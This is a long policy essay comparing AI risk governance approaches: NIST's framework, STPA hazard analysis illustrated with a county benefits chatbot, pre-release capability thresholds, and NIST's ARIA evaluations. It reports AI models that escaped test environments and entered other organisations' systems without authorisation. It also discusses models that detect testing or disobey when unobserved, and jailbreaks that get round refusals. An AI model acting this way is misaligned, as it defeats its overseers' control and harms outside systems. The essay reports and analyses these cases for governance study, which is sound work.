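A healthcare example fits that claim better. A model that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care used past healthcare costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients spend less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy had introduced it. The model could predict costs very accurately and still direct care to the wrong people. A developer could correct much of this by training the model to predict illness instead of spending, but would have to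 know something about who gets healthcare in America to see that the correction was necessary.

### A hazard analysis of the benefits office

Leveson and Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems before anyone is hurt. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains its four steps. The analyst identifies losses and hazards, diagrams who controls what, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out how each could happen.

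Suppose an analyst applies STPA to the county after it has followed NIST's framework and put the assistant on its website. The assistant now sends every question about seasonal earnings to a callback list, as the department head required.

The first step is to name the losses. A loss in STPA is damage to anything a stakeholder values, so it can include lost income or dignity as well as injury. The county's main loss would be an eligible household going without support. In looking for hazards, the analyst follows Leveson and assumes that outside conditions are at their worst. The analyst writes down two:

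- an eligible applicant believes that the county has turned them down;
- an eligible applicant still needs an answer, but the county has stopped trying to give one.

The analyst then sets the system's boundary to include conditions the county and its suppliers can influence, such as the callback procedure and the vendor's contract. The length of the cherry harvest falls outside it.

In the second step, the analyst records each controller (a person, an organisation or a piece of software) and the feedback it gets.

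| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The language model | Trains and updates it | Test scores, reports from vendors |
| Vendor | The assistant | Writes its instructions, sets its filters | Error logs, complaints from the county |
| Department head | The service | Sets its scope, staffing and callback rules | Monthly figures on the queue and on callbacks |
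| Assistant | The conversation | Answers, or offers a callback | What the applicant types |
| Caseworker | The callback request | Telephones the applicant, closes the request | Whether anyone picks up |

The last column has a gap. None of the five finds out whether the applicant went on to apply.

The third step is to search for unsafe control actions, in which a controller does something harmful, fails to do something necessary, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. The assistant could tell an eligible applicant that they don't qualify, or fail to offer a callback. A caseworker could call when the applicant can't answer, or close the request after too few attempts. The county's tests covered both of the assistant's possible failures but neither of the caseworker's.

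In the fourth step, the analyst writes a story in which the unsafe action happens. The farm worker opens the chat at ten at night and asks whether last summer's wages count as income. The assistant recognises a question about seasonal earnings, offers a callback and takes a telephone number. A caseworker calls at half past ten the next morning and again at two, but the worker is in an orchard and misses both calls because the phone is in a truck. County procedure allows a caseworker to close a request after two unanswered calls, so the caseworker closes it. That evening the worker sees two missed calls from a withheld number, ignores them and keeps waiting for the county to call, so the family never applies.

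The language model interpreted the question correctly, the assistant followed its instructions, and the caseworker followed the procedure. According to the department's monthly report, every applicant who asked for a callback got one within a working day. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that outside conditions and the system's state can lead to a loss even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

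Dobbe's four conditions for controlling a process safely help explain what went wrong. A controller needs the ability to act, a way to observe the process, an accurate model of it, and a goal that includes the safety constraints. The caseworker could act but could not observe whether the applicant still needed help. The procedure also relied on a poor model, in which not answering the phone meant the applicant had lost interest. Leveson finds that accidents often happen when the controller's model does not match the real process.

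Dobbe's own example also involves benefits. Dutch authorities, who used a risk classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. Many families went deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the authorities had no model of what a wrong accusation would do to a household, and so had no safeguard against it. Better feedback would have exposed the harm sooner, but it would not have made the risk scores fair, because the system's algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income.

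The analyst turns a hazard into a requirement by inverting it, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does for advanced AI systems. Here, the requirement is that the county must not close a request until the applicant has an answer or says they no longer need one. The county could meet it with evening calls and text messages, or by having the assistant ask when the applicant is free to talk. Leveson's approach favours redesigns that remove a hazard altogether. If benefits law allowed it, the county could treat a callback request as the start of an application, so that the family would lose nothing by missing a call.

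### What the NIST steps would have recorded

The county's NIST file contains most of the facts in this story. Staff recorded under MAP 1.1 that most evening visitors use phones, and under MAP 3.5 that the assistant would offer a callback on the next working day. A reader who compared the two entries might ask what evening visitors do during the day. NIST's text allows that question, but no subcategory requires anyone to ask it. In STPA, the analyst must consider when each control action would be unsafe, and "telephones the applicant" is one of those actions.

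The county's numbers would not have helped it find this problem. Its estimate of six deterred households a month counted only people who received a misleading answer, and the farm worker received no answer. In the lobby trial, the assistant passed if it offered a callback. The weekly reading of conversations would show a polite exchange ending with a telephone number. The county's best chance of finding the problem would be its monthly call with the food bank, set up under GOVERN 5, but by then some families would already have gone without support.

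The two approaches also have different aims. NIST's framework lets the county accept some harm. An analyst using system safety tries to keep the system out of hazardous states under every condition the analysis foresees, with no allowance for a few failures. *Unsafe at any AUC* adds that nobody can prove a system absolutely safe. Leveson also distrusts the probabilities on which a tolerance depends. The county's estimate somewhat supports this distrust, since it rested partly on caseworkers' guess. But the county has a limited budget, and the department head can't use STPA alone to decide whether to spend it on evening calls or on better Spanish answers. Even a rough estimate of how many households each would help is useful for that decision.

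The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, because the example was built to contain the kind of fault STPA is good at finding. A thoughtful caseworker could have spotted it while filling in the Map file. An analyst could also have drawn the STPA diagram carelessly and not considered where applicants are at 10:30 in the morning.

### Four charges against current governance

Critics have developed this reasoning into four charges against AI governance in general, including laws, government testing institutes and voluntary frameworks. They give NIST some credit for looking beyond the model, so the charges apply less to its text than to much of the rest of AI governance.

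The first charge is that each organisation reduces the hazards in its own component, but nobody checks whether their combined work reduces harm. In the county's case, the AI company improves the model, the vendor improves the filters and the county trains its caseworkers, but none of them handles the callback problem. This is a fair criticism of NIST's text, which calls for shared responsibility without assigning anyone to assess the whole system. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness, because its requirements apply only within the boundary each organisation draws. *Unsafe at any AUC* goes further and says that few if any approaches to risk management in computing are known to be able to find system-level problems.

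The second criticism is that developers and deployers manage their own risks. They have the access and technical knowledge to do this, but they aren't independent and don't represent the people who bear the consequences. The criticism also applies to the texts themselves, since NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both let each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

*Unsafe at any AUC* uses Silicon Valley Bank to show what can go wrong when an organisation judges its own risks. The bank ran an internal stress test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. It responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed after rates rose. In NIST's terms, the bank carried out Measure and then failed at Manage. The paper warns that organisations using NIST's framework could likewise look for risks as a formality without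 controlling them. It also objects that the framework needs a lot of interpretation before anyone can apply it to a particular system, and questions the use of a checklist that people can ignore without consequences.

Outside participation is a partial remedy that NIST already recommends, but organisations can do it badly. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites a study of the US AI industry in which companies mostly used participation to gather commercially useful opinions, usually started it late, and rarely included affected people who were not users.

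The third charge is that organisations rely too heavily on benchmarks, red teaming and other technical tests, and neglect interviews, observation and knowledge of the field in which people will use the system. This is mainly a criticism of practice, because NIST's text and ISO/IEC 42005 both leave room for other methods. When the American and British government institutes jointly tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, they relied mainly on technical tests of the models' capabilities. Those tests suited the institutes' questions about weapons and cyberattacks, but could not have revealed much about how the models would work in a benefits office.

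The fourth criticism is that governance focuses too much on models. This applies to frontier safety frameworks and to the parts of the EU's AI Act that give special duties to developers of the most powerful models. It mostly doesn't apply to NIST's 2023 framework or ISO/IEC 42001, which are about organisations. American federal agencies have also had to assess particular uses of AI under rules issued in 2024, and the Trump administration kept this approach when it reissued the rules in 2025.

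### Tracing a harm through the system

Some critics use an approach called handoff analysis to find what an organisation overlooks when it automates a task. The analyst asks how a function changes when software takes it over from a person, and who gains or loses work, information and power as a result. A manager may assume that only the worker changes. When a caseworker answered the county's telephone, "answering questions" included hearing a caller hesitate and explaining the rule again, and perhaps mentioning a second programme that the caller had never heard of. The county gave the assistant only the questions, and may not have known that the job included these other tasks.

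Critics have also applied their approach to image-based sexual abuse, the creation or distribution of intimate images without the consent of the person shown. Generative models have made it easy to produce convincing fakes of real people. A model developer can block many such outputs but can't remove an image already circulating or stop someone from making a new one with a different model.

American policy has therefore addressed the problem at several points. In 2024, model developers and data providers made voluntary commitments to the White House to keep abusive images out of training data, and the developers also agreed to test their models to guard against producing such images. Payment companies agreed to help cut off businesses that sell the images, and Microsoft agreed to a pilot that removes copies of survivor-reported images from its search results. A 2022 law already let victims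 sue people who disclose real images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish such images, real or fake, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them when a victim gives notice.

The critics argue that different organisations are suited to different parts of this work. A company that compiles training data can remove abusive images once, for every developer who uses the data. Charities that work with survivors are better at identifying the images than data companies or developers, and survivors trust them more. The case is a good argument for dividing up the work, but it does not establish that the combined measures have reduced abuse. Two of the measures act on models and data, which shows that such action has a place in a sociotechnical plan.

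From this analysis, critics draw four recommendations for policymakers:

- start from a particular harm and map the technical and organisational parts of the system that contribute to it;
- have deployers assess the risks of their specific use, instead of every risk AI might pose;
- require or encourage developers and deployers to bring in outside experts, including in decisions about where to act;
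- pay for the research, staff and test facilities that this work needs.

The second proposal would reduce the county's work by letting its staff ignore weapons and fake photographs and concentrate on applicants. The third would give the legal aid clinic a say in the callback rules before the county adopted them. The fourth matters most to a county with two IT staff, which could send its AI assistant to a shared state facility for testing with real applicants. None of the four conflicts with NIST's framework, but the third would make one of its voluntary suggestions mandatory or add an incentive to follow it.

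### Cost, boundaries and proof

Defenders of the existing frameworks have a practical objection. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls STPA labour-intensive and says that its cost, not its value, limits its use. In one of Rismani and colleagues' three case studies, on an automated insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists monthly for eight months. In another, on image generators, the researcher held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. A large hospital might afford this for one important system, but a county could not do it for every piece of software it buys. Twenty counties with similar assistants could share one analysis, but they would risk the portability error if one county's applicants mostly worked night shifts.

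It is also hard to know how far to trace the conditions of use. The callback problem leads to the county's staffing, its staffing to its budget, and its budget to state politics. Selbst and colleagues concede that no one can design for every social circumstance, and that including everything would lose the benefits of abstraction. They suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical ones. Leveson's rule is more useful to an analyst because it draws the boundary around conditions that designers can partly control. Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, offer another way to limit the search. They grouped the weaknesses that arise when organisations use machine learning under eight headings, then checked the headings through interviews about two real applications.

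Any boundary still reflects the judgement of whoever draws it. Dobbe acknowledges that system safety methods can reinforce or impose power relationships, and therefore wants vulnerable people to take part in the analysis. A department head who considered callbacks a staffing matter could leave them out of the diagram, and the analysis would then not identify any problems with them.

The most serious reply is that critics have not shown their methods reduce harm from AI. Rismani and colleagues found only a handful of earlier attempts to apply STPA to AI systems. Their own case studies show that researchers can, with some changes, use the method on three quite different kinds of AI, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm. System safety has a long record in aviation and nuclear power, where everyone agrees that a crash or a meltdown is a loss. People disagree much more about what counts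 as harm from AI, as Rismani and colleagues point out, so success in those industries may not carry over.

*Unsafe at any AUC* lists as open questions whether Leveson's accident model will be as useful for AI, and whether translating social harms into engineering terms will strip out much of their meaning. It also warns that people could mistake a completed analysis for a safe system, much the same criticism it makes of checklists. But NIST has yet to develop a way to measure its own framework's effectiveness, so its defenders can't claim an advantage here. A county choosing between NIST's framework and STPA would have to rely on argument and its own trials. It could reasonably keep NIST's framework for the whole service and use STPA for the few steps where a mistake would cause a family to lose its income.

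Dobbe goes much further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that a claim about safety means nothing without a context of use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. This is right if "safe" means that a model will do no harm wherever people use it. But developers can still do useful work before release, since some safeguards built into a model carry over to later uses.

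## The argument for managing risk in the model before release

People who want to manage the most serious risks before release think this works better than asking every deployer to guard against them separately. For example, an AI company only has to train its model once to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent, and the organisations that deploy the model don't need to know any chemistry.

A small number of companies train the most capable models, and many organisations build on them. If twenty counties with similar assistants each had to test whether the underlying model could help someone grow a pathogen, they would need twenty teams of biologists. They would also need a version of the model without its filters, which the AI company would probably refuse to give them. A county with two IT staff could not run such a test. The drawback of relying on one company's work is that a trick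 that gets round the model's refusals may work in all twenty counties.

Deployers also rarely encounter the most dangerous users. Someone planning to attack a water plant has no reason to use a benefits assistant when they can open an account with the AI company or download a model whose developer has published its weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can use them to run the model. NIST's Map function has an organisation describe its users, but a person running a downloaded model at home is both deployer and user, and will not carry out that step.

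A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Trump administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such an order could not recall published weights, because the copies are on other people's machines. Those people can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer's last chance to manage these risks is therefore before it publishes the weights.

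Some dangers arise while the developer is still testing. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. A deployer's monitoring plan could not have caught these incidents. Sociotechnical critics, who think AI governance already focuses too much on models, could reply that an internet connection is itself a condition of use. That is true, but only the people running the tests could have disconnected it.

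### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own rules require more safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies thresholds to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI chose areas where it thought a model could plausibly cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be measurable, new compared with what was possible in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

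Each area has two thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests, then more expensive ones, such as trials with specialists, if they need a closer look. They report the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. These can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching accounts for misuse, restricting who gets access, and protecting the weights from theft. The advisory group reviews a second report on whether the safeguards are adequate and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides,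 and a committee of the board oversees the process. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development.

The procedure resembles the county's two go/no-go decisions, but OpenAI can follow it without knowing what any customer wants the model for. It has to imagine an attacker and assess what the model would add to that attacker's abilities.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also shows the limits of the approach. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved it to its usage rules and its investigations of misuse. That was reasonable, because people can use a persuasive model to advertise shoes or to sway an election, and testing the model can't determine which they will do. OpenAI also sets the thresholds it has to meet, and it allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable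 safeguards, provided that it said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Moving the work earlier and shifting the burden of proof

Software engineers call doing security work earlier in development a "shift left", because they draw development as a line running from left to right. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) proposed the same shift for the most capable AI models. It suggested research on writing safety requirements as safety-critical industries do, and on choosing training data more carefully. For example, a developer might exclude papers on making viruses more transmissible, so that the model learns fewer dangerous facts that it would then have to refuse to share.

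Ee and his co-authors, who work at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want developers to begin with NIST's functions and add detail for catastrophic risks. In its later *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, IAPS asked NIST to recommend that developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities that would trigger an incident response. It also asked for several safeguards that fail independently of one another.

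Two safeguards work much better together if they fail independently. If a model's refusals fail against one skilled attacker in 100, and account monitoring misses one in 100 for unrelated reasons, one attacker in 10,000 gets past both. If the same disguise defeats both, one in 100 still gets through. Ee and colleagues illustrate the danger of shared failures with a bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms, but the break-up and the fall defeated three of them, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation.

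Their proposal also covers the period after release. They compared it with the voluntary commitments leading companies made in July 2023 and found gaps in how those commitments handled model review before deployment, and monitoring and incident response afterwards.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) goes further, proposing that developers be required to show that the risks from their activities stay below set levels. A regulator would name the categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, for example 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where developers must show that a reactor's design has an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

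The evidence would come from a model's outputs, its internal workings and its training. Outputs alone are weak evidence if a model can detect when someone is testing it. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest testing the developer's tools. Testers prepare 100 models that behave identically in a set of situations, but train an undisclosed number of them to disobey when they infer that nobody is paying attention. The developer has to identify those models by examining their internals. The developer would also submit evidence about its information security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies.

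This would answer the complaint that NIST lets each organisation choose its own risk tolerance, because the regulator would choose it. But AI developers would struggle to prove that they had met it, because they have nothing comparable to the failure rates of pumps and valves that nuclear engineers use to estimate risk. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research into models' internal mechanisms had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and don't specify whether the figures apply per year or per model. Another of their examples is a 1 in 10,000 limit on the risk of AI causing widespread discrimination in fields such as hiring and policing. No developer could show from the model alone that it met this limit, because the risk depends on how employers and police forces use the model.

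### The US voluntary arrangements of 2026

The US government has moved towards testing models before release but has not made it compulsory. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. A model that does well enough on it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies.

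The Trump administration finalised its voluntary AI safety tests at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The tests measure hacking capabilities, but a White House official did not immediately explain the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and it remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the question of which models it covers as unanswered. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or the review was too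 short.

The White House plan for vetting AI would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. If "open" means that developers publish the weights, nobody can recall these models after release, so the exemption is hard to reconcile with the case for managing risk beforehand. It may do little harm if the exempted models are too weak to pose much risk, but outsiders cannot check that without seeing the framework.

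The second arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX (Mascellino's report from September lists Musk under xAI). They agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
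- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord had no dates until 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is due to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The administration may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards,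 according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

The public details of both arrangements mainly concern developers. The accord extends to deployment, but its controls are meant to monitor the model, for example to ensure that it does not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the five dated commitments gives a deployer a task or a right to information. If the county's AI company signed the accord, the company's auditor could approve every control without learning that a benefits office uses the model.

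The June order deals more with the places where harm would occur. It directed agencies to extend defensive cyber tools to states, local authorities and critical infrastructure, and to set up a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities. Both measures could help protect a water company from attackers who use AI, but they would not help it judge whether its own AI monitoring system suits a pumping station.

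### Why the same output can be harmless or harmful

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that developers can build much safety into a model. They use phishing emails as an example. A phishing email may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment, but honest colleagues send the same message every day. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

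They extend the argument to biological weapons. Information on creating pathogens was already online, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions an attacker would ask are about general biology, so a developer that wanted to be certain of not helping would have to make its model refuse all bioengineering questions. For disinformation, an attacker could ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

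Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. They want red teams to look for early signs of new attack methods so that defenders can prepare. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that finds an attack it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, which gives it a reason not to look. The accord raises the same concern because each company hires its own auditor.

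They say the argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and bias. Some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they want models to refuse to produce it. They also think studying models makes sense when the problem is people relying on flawed legal or medical advice, which is close to the county's situation.

### The upstream reply

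Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts many of these points but rejects the general conclusion. Some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

A model that cannot distinguish honest users from attackers can either answer everyone or refuse everyone. Refusing is worthwhile if the extra harm from answering exceeds the value that honest users would lose. The rough calculation below illustrates this choice, using only invented figures.

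| Request | Who asks | Expected extra harm from answering | Value lost by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive work email | 1,000,000 people, 100 of them phishers | $100,000 | About $1 million |
| Detailed steps for making a known pathogen spread more easily | 10,000 people, one of them a capable attacker | $10 million | About $1 million |
| General advice on growing cells | 1,000,000 people, one of them the same attacker | $100,000 | About $100 million |

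In this example, each phishing email does $1,000 of extra damage, and each honest email is worth $1 to its sender. The detailed pathogen answer raises the chance of a $100 billion outbreak by 1 in 10,000, while the general advice raises it by 1 in a million. Each honest biologist loses $100 when the model refuses. On these numbers, the developer should block the detailed pathogen answer and allow the email and the general advice.

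The result for pathogens depends heavily on how much the answer raises the chance of harm. If the detailed steps also raised it by only one in a million, because an attacker could find them online, the expected harm would fall to $100,000 and refusing would cost more than it saved. Much of the dispute about biological weapons is therefore about the size of this increase, which changes as models improve. If a developer finds that its model has crossed a threshold such as OpenAI's High, that is evidence that the model does raise the chance of harm. It would weaken the 2024 argument for that model, but not the argument about phishing.

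The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest, because a developer can act on how people use a model without changing the model. It can review an account's history and suspend it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this, and argue that it is much easier than building safety into a model because analysts can look at hundreds of queries together. A developer can also let verified biologists use a version that refuses less, so that refusing everyone else blocks less legitimate work. Both measures work only if the developer hosts the model. Once it publishes the weights, society has to rely on the developer's decisions before release and on defences such as email scanners and controls on laboratory supplies.

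The case for managing risk before release is strongest for rare, extreme harms in which the model gives an attacker an ability they would otherwise lack, and for models that act dangerously in the developer's own tests. It also holds for content that is harmful no matter who has it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits phishing, disinformation and cheating on homework, where the harm comes from how someone uses ordinary output.

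Cyberattacks fall between the two. A report of a flaw in a water company's software helps the company fix it and helps an attacker exploit it, so a model that refused to look for flaws would also hurt defenders. In early 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought open models added little risk here, at least in finding vulnerabilities automatically. But they also wanted early warning of models that could carry out a whole attack, and the government's cyber benchmark could provide it. A water company could use thirty days' notice if someone told it which systems to repair.

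Preventing mistakes like the county's takes work both on the model before release and where it is used. The AI company can make its model less likely to invent an eligibility rule, which would benefit every county that uses it. But the company has no way of knowing that the county's income limits changed in October, or that the farm worker was in an orchard when the caseworker called.

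## How well testing before release predicts what happens in use

If an AI company's tests before release give a good estimate of how often people will come to harm, the company doesn't need to know about a county's October rule change. Whether tests can do this is a factual question on which the three positions on deployment context disagree. Managing serious risks in the model depends on test results holding after release. Sociotechnical critics expect the results to change once users, staff and procedures are involved. NIST's framework takes a middle position, because MEASURE 2.3 calls for tests under conditions similar to deployment and so assumes that testers can imitate those conditions well enough.

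### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort tests into three layers by what the tester examines. They draw on system safety, which holds that context determines whether a capability causes harm.

Capability evaluation covers the AI system and its technical parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters. A tester might count factual errors or check whether answers get worse in Spanish. Human interaction evaluation covers the people who use the system. Testers check whether the system does its job at the point of use, which groups it works for, and whether it has side effects such as over-reliance. Systemic impact evaluation covers the larger structures around the system, from a single clinic to a labour market.

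In the case of misinformation, a capability test can show that a system tends to produce false statements. The risk that those statements mislead people depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the product clearly labels synthetic content. Any loss of public trust in the news also depends on other factors, including fact-checkers and people's expectations of the media.

In the benefits office example, the vendor's 500 questions with answers written by caseworkers are a capability test, and the county's trial with 40 applicants in its lobby is a human interaction test. Nobody has run a systemic test, which might compare how many eligible households apply in counties with and without an assistant. Such a test can find effects too small to notice in a trial. If one conversation in 300 led an eligible household to give up, the county would probably not see it among 40 applicants.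 At that rate, across twenty counties with 3,000 conversations a month each, 200 eligible households would give up every month.

Testers can work on all the layers at once. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) suggest that model developers are best placed to examine capabilities, application developers and public authorities to examine use, and broader public stakeholders to examine effects on society. Under that division, the vendor and perhaps a state agency would be responsible for finding out whether applicants misread a cautious reply.

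### Where the existing tests are

Weidinger and her colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Of these, 85.6 per cent tested capabilities, 9.1 per cent tested human interaction and 5.3 per cent tested systemic impact, according to Weidinger and Isaac. The count covers published methods. It doesn't measure how often they were used or how much work each took, which may range from an afternoon for a benchmark to months for a study of users.

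Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, repeated the review with a systematic search of academic databases and policy organisations' websites. They examined more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023 and found the same shortage of tests that consider context. Many of the same researchers did both reviews, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The search also covered only publications in English.

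These figures are now three years old. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, have since mapped the coverage of social impact evaluations by developers and outside parties. Work from 2026 suggests the imbalance has persisted. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that when safety tests involve people, they typically rate the model's outputs rather than work with the model. Rating an answer as dangerous or helpful does not show what a user would do with it.

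Even a capability test may examine a different system from the one people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, an audit published in August 2026, found that a model's output changes depending on how people access it and whether it can search the web. Benchmarks often test only one access route, usually a programming interface that most users never see, and report a single accuracy figure. According to the audit, the draft federal guidelines for automated benchmarks could leave the same gap if they rely on that interface.

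The shortage of tests with users is also a problem for people who want to manage risk in the model. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry depends on what a novice can do with the model, and experts reading the model's answers can only guess what a novice could do with them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that biosecurity experts disagree substantially about how much risk AI adds.

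### How NIST designed the ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA programme tested the same applications with and without ordinary users. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. NIST required every application to go through fixed-prompt model testing, red teaming and field testing.

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) explains why NIST wanted model testing, red teaming and field testing. An evaluator needs to know what a system outputs, but also whether anyone will see the output, how they will interpret it, whether they will act on it, and what will happen if they do.

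*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot that used three low-stakes scenarios to represent more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without revealing anything that happens after a given episode. This represented control over dangerous information, such as details about biological materials. Meal Planner adapted recipes to people's diets and represented the risk that a system serves some groups worse than others. Pathfinder planned trips and represented the risk of confabulation.

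These substitutes let NIST test with the public safely and reuse the scenarios later. They represent some risks better than others. A traveller who gets a wrong bus route is in a similar position to an applicant who gets a wrong income limit. But someone who wants to know how *Friends* ends behaves very differently from someone seeking a pathogen, and developers work much harder to guard against the second person. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about the extreme risks that capability thresholds are meant to catch.

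In the meal scenario, the fixed prompts asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then varied the request with constraints such as a vegetarian diet, coeliac disease or a $50 budget. Red teamers tried to get forbidden ingredients into a recipe, or to make the application withhold food advice it should have given. Field testers planned a meal around their own needs and preferences. Each then completed a questionnaire.

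The red teaming was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled in the online exercise in autumn 2024, according to Kennedy and colleagues. Field testing was much smaller. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the example scores NIST published for three of the applications draw on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

Human judgement adds context to a measurement, but also uncertainty. Seven annotators reviewed 508 dialogues from the whole pilot and often found it hard to decide whether an application had broken a rule. Before calibration, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not determine the answer 111 times. The calibrated results contain 49 yes answers and 218 no answers. The share of violations among the definite answers was 29 per cent before calibration and 18 per cent after it.

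### Working out the risk scores

NIST combines the results into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a score from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. The pilot version measures only validity and reliability, which roughly means whether an application does what its users need.

For red teaming and field testing, NIST averages a score from the annotators' labels with one from the testers' questionnaires. The trip planner, Application A, scored 3.52 from annotators and 2.24 from testers in red teaming, for an average of 2.88. In field testing, it scored 3.06 from annotators and 1.67 from testers, for an average of 2.36. The result for the fixed prompts, 0.72, uses only the annotators' score because an engineer typically ran the prompts from a script and nobody filled in a questionnaire. The overall score is the highest of the three results, 2.88.

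| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
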